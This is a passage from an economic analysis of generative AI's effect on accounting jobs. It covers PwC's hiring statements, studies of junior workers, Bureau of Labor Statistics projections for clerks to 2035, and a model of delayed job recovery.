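Accounting firms grew, but most of the new jobs went to people who were not accountants. There was reinstatement within firms but displacement, or at least stagnation, within the occupation. Few of the tax preparers and clerks who lost their jobs could have become software developers.

Pay again helps to distinguish a shortage of workers from weak demand for them. Accountants' average pay in these firms rose by 11 per cent in four years, but fell by about 7 per cent after inflation. Clerks' pay rose by nearly 18 per cent and almost kept up with prices. CPA Trendlines argues that the "talent crisis" is really a fall in firms' demand for accountants, and the pay figures fit that explanation better than they fit a shortage.

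Generative AI can explain only part of this, because the period begins more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The figures also leave out most accountants and clerks, since most accountants work for companies outside the accounting industry and accounting firms employ only about 6 per cent of clerks.

### What PwC announced and what it did

In September 2025 the British firm of PwC, one of the Big Four, planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs as its chief executive looked to AI (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). In October 2026 the firm confirmed that it had hired about 1,300 entry-level recruits, "broadly consistent" with the year before (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*), so recruitment had stopped falling but had not recovered.

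Marco Amitrano, chief executive of PwC UK, now rejects the idea that AI is reducing the number of young people the firm hires. He instead blames an unstable economy and low investment, and he expects graduate recruitment to "push back up". Two months earlier, Paul Griggs, who heads PwC in the United States, had said that his firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Both statements may be accurate, since the two men run different firms in the same network. PwC sells advice on AI and competes for graduates, so its leaders have reasons to make either claim.

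In September 2026, The Irish Times' *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade* (2026) reported a larger measured change, with PwC's staff down by more than 4,000, or almost 12 per cent. Those figures imply about 34,000 people before the cut, far too few for PwC's global network. They appear to describe the group that the British firm reports on, which also covers the Middle East and the Channel Islands.

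Falling revenue is a more obvious cause of the reduction than AI. Business Quarter's *PwC group revenue falls three per cent* (2026) reports that the group's revenue fell by about 15 per cent in the Middle East amid regional conflict, and its consulting revenue by about 10 per cent, while revenue in Britain grew by 2 per cent. The count also does not separate auditors from consultants. Bramwell's *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026* (2026) reports that PwC's global revenue rose by 3.5 per cent in local currencies to a record $60.2 billion in the year to June 2026. Demand for its services as a whole had therefore not collapsed.

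In *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, Ward-Brennan (2026) asked the Big Four about their British graduate training and found that each firm had recently overhauled it or was doing so. She also mentions reports of smaller graduate intakes, which she links to both AI and the weak economy. Graduates are staying longer after they finish training because there are fewer jobs to move to. That alone would reduce the number of places for the next year's intake.

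### Fewer openings for young workers

Studies of the wider economy suggest that young workers have been the most affected so far. Esposito and Zhang summarise several of these studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. The data company Revelio Labs applied the same method to profile data and found a gap of 20 per cent for the youngest workers and 7 per cent for workers of all ages in August 2026. Estrada reports that a working paper by Harvard researchers similarly found that firms that adopted generative AI hired fewer juniors, while their senior staff were much less affected.

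Some studies find no clear effect. A Danish study that Esposito and Zhang cite used government records and ruled out changes in earnings or hours greater than 2 per cent two years after workers adopted AI. Rinehart (2026) notes in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* that Brynjolfsson's result is concentrated in software and customer service. He also cites Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, who found "no strong evidence" of an impact in American employment data.

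Evidence on juniors in accounting itself is more limited. Lawrence (2026), in *Accounting's big 'wake-up call'*, reports that companies using the personnel software BambooHR hired three senior people in accounting and finance for each entry-level one. BambooHR's finance chief links this to AI, which he thinks lets senior staff do work they used to delegate. But without an earlier ratio for comparison, this does not show a change in hiring, and the link to AI is his opinion.

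If young people do bear most of the loss, AI will have had the opposite effect to the tractor on Midwestern farms, where older men lost work rather than new entrants. Junior accountants usually start with routine entries and reconciliations, which are the first tasks the new software does.

### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6 per cent between 2025 and 2035, from 1,532,400 to 1,446,800, while employment in all occupations grows by 3 per cent. It attributes the decline to software that lets fewer people do the same work, and it expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advising.

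This forecast implies a loss of about 8,600 jobs a year, less than half the average of 20,000 a year since 2002. If AI speeds up the automation of bookkeeping, jobs should disappear faster than before. The projection therefore looks cautious, much as Hunt and Hunt's forecast for clerks did in 1986.

The Bureau also projects 144,100 openings a year for clerks, all of them to replace people who leave the occupation. Employers could make the whole cut without dismissing anybody by leaving roughly one in 17 of these openings unfilled. Dismissals will still happen, because the openings will not always arise at the firms that need fewer clerks.

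### Why payroll data might not show the effect yet

Esposito and Zhang, who both work for the AI company micro1, compared 72 American industries to see whether those more exposed to AI had lost more jobs. They used government counts of jobs gained and lost at individual workplaces. Between the end of 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, workplaces that were already open lost jobs equal to 13.6 per cent of 2019 employment, and new workplaces added more jobs than that. The loss was 1.1 percentage points greater in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. New workplaces did not add more jobs in the more exposed industries either.

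The estimate is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a sizeable effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about 2.6 points less job loss to 4.8 points more. Comparing industries is a poor way to detect a change in accounting, because only 14 per cent of clerks work in the professional services industry that includes accounting firms. The rest are spread across construction, shops, wholesalers, hospitals and other employers. If every industry cut its clerks by a tenth, a comparison between industries would show no effect.

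To explain the lack of a gap, Esposito and Zhang built a model in which a firm gives a task to AI when the computing and the time a person spends reviewing and correcting the result together cost less than having a person do the task. In the model, AI then becomes 50 per cent more efficient in its use of computing, and starting a new product takes a quarter less of a founder's effort. Firms immediately need fewer hours for their existing products, but they take time to sell more of them or bring out new ones, so losses come before gains.

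The table shows total paid hours in three versions of the model, compared with what they would have been without the improvement.

| When AI improves | How soon existing products can expand | Largest fall in paid hours | Time to recover | Change after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediately | −0.07% | 4.1 years | +0.27% |
| All at once | Gradually | −4.6% | 3.0 years | +0.32% |
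| Over seven years | Gradually | −0.23% | 6.8 years | +0.32% |

Esposito and Zhang argue that the data rule out the middle row, since a fall of 4.6 per cent would have been visible in payrolls. The last row fits the data because its dip of 0.23 per cent is too small to see. They also note that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. The lack of a visible fall is therefore not evidence for their model, and it does not assure that the gains will follow.

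The recovery also depends on how strongly the model assumes people choose to work less as their incomes rise. With a stronger response, hours are still about half a per cent below their starting level after 15 years. That is not necessarily a bad outcome, since people in the model are richer. But the model has one representative household, so it cannot show a clerk losing a job while a software developer gains one.

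### The case for expecting the old pattern

In *The AI moment in accounting will follow a familiar pattern*, John Munden (2026) argues that early forecasts about personal computers, the internet and cloud software were wrong mostly about timing. He expects AI to change accountancy greatly, but more slowly than AI's promoters predict. Rinehart compares AI with the tractor before the Farmall, when tractors suited wheat but not corn. He argues that companies will see large gains only after they reorganise their work, and that few have done so.

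The comparison with the early tractor is less reassuring than Rinehart suggests. Most of the tractor's labour savings came after manufacturers had made it useful for nearly every field task. If AI is at the stage the tractor had reached in the early 1920s, its small effect on jobs so far is a poor guide to its eventual effect. Rinehart's better point is that slow change gives people time to adjust. But even though the tractor spread slowly, the farm workers displaced in the 1930s had trouble finding other jobs because the rest of the economy was shrinking.

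The best evidence that new work is already appearing comes from business start-ups. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more start-ups in industries where AI can do more of the tasks of founding a firm. One of them also found that employment and wages grew in those industries, including in the occupations most exposed to AI. Every new firm needs accounts, so more firms could mean more bookkeeping. But the new firms are smaller, and a founder who uses AI to start a business may also use it to keep the books.

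### The case against

A strong argument for expecting AI to break the pattern is that it could weaken the reinstatement effect, in which automation creates new tasks for workers. When spreadsheets took over the arithmetic, accountants could move to interpreting the results because a spreadsheet could not explain them to a client. In Choi and Xie's study, accountants moved from data entry to writing to clients and checking quality, but generative AI can also draft letters and check entries. New tasks could therefore go to software from the start.

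In Esposito and Zhang's model, paid hours recover even though AI does as large a share of the work on new products as on old ones, because cheaper production raises output and people still have to review the results. This is only a partial reply because it depends on how much AI improves. If AI became good enough to need almost no review, output would have to grow enormously to keep the same number of people at work.

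AI is also spreading faster than personal computers did. Esposito and Zhang report that 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their job by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after its first usable version, which they date to 2019. Personal computers took 16 years to reach that level, and the internet took about seven. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI took three and a half years.

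Employers can absorb a slow decline in the number of clerks through retirements and resignations. Roughly one clerk in ten leaves the occupation each year. When the number of jobs falls by 1 per cent a year, as it has since 2002, employers still replace about nine in ten of those who leave. If it fell by 10 per cent a year, they would hire almost nobody, and any faster decline would force them to dismiss clerks.

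Companies can start using AI much faster than they can reorganise around it. Only 24 per cent of American businesses with employees used AI in any function by October 2026, according to the census survey that Esposito and Zhang cite. Rinehart reports that managers blame scattered, poor-quality data and unconnected systems, the same obstacles that kept intercompany reconciliation from disappearing. These obstacles are a good reason to expect delay, but they may not last as long this time, because generative AI can read documents in different formats, which earlier matching software could not do.

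The hardest difference to dismiss is that AI can be used for judgement as well as arithmetic. Older programs could do only the bookkeeping for which someone could write down the rules, and people did the rest. People who think the precedent still holds answer that AI makes good judgement more valuable. Choi and Xie's results support them, since experienced accountants gained more from AI than beginners did. But in an earlier study of call-centre staff, which Rinehart describes, the least skilled workers gained the most, 34 per cent against an average of 14 per cent. The accounting result therefore may not hold for other work, or for later tools that make fewer mistakes for an expert to catch.

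Judgement may stay valuable, but accountants have usually acquired it by doing the routine work that AI now does. Estrada reports that half the executives in a Boston Consulting Group survey already saw their staff losing skills. Tucker proposes hiring fewer juniors and giving each of them more of the difficult cases, such as reconciliations that software cannot settle. That could keep up the supply of experienced accountants, but it would leave fewer places for people entering the profession.
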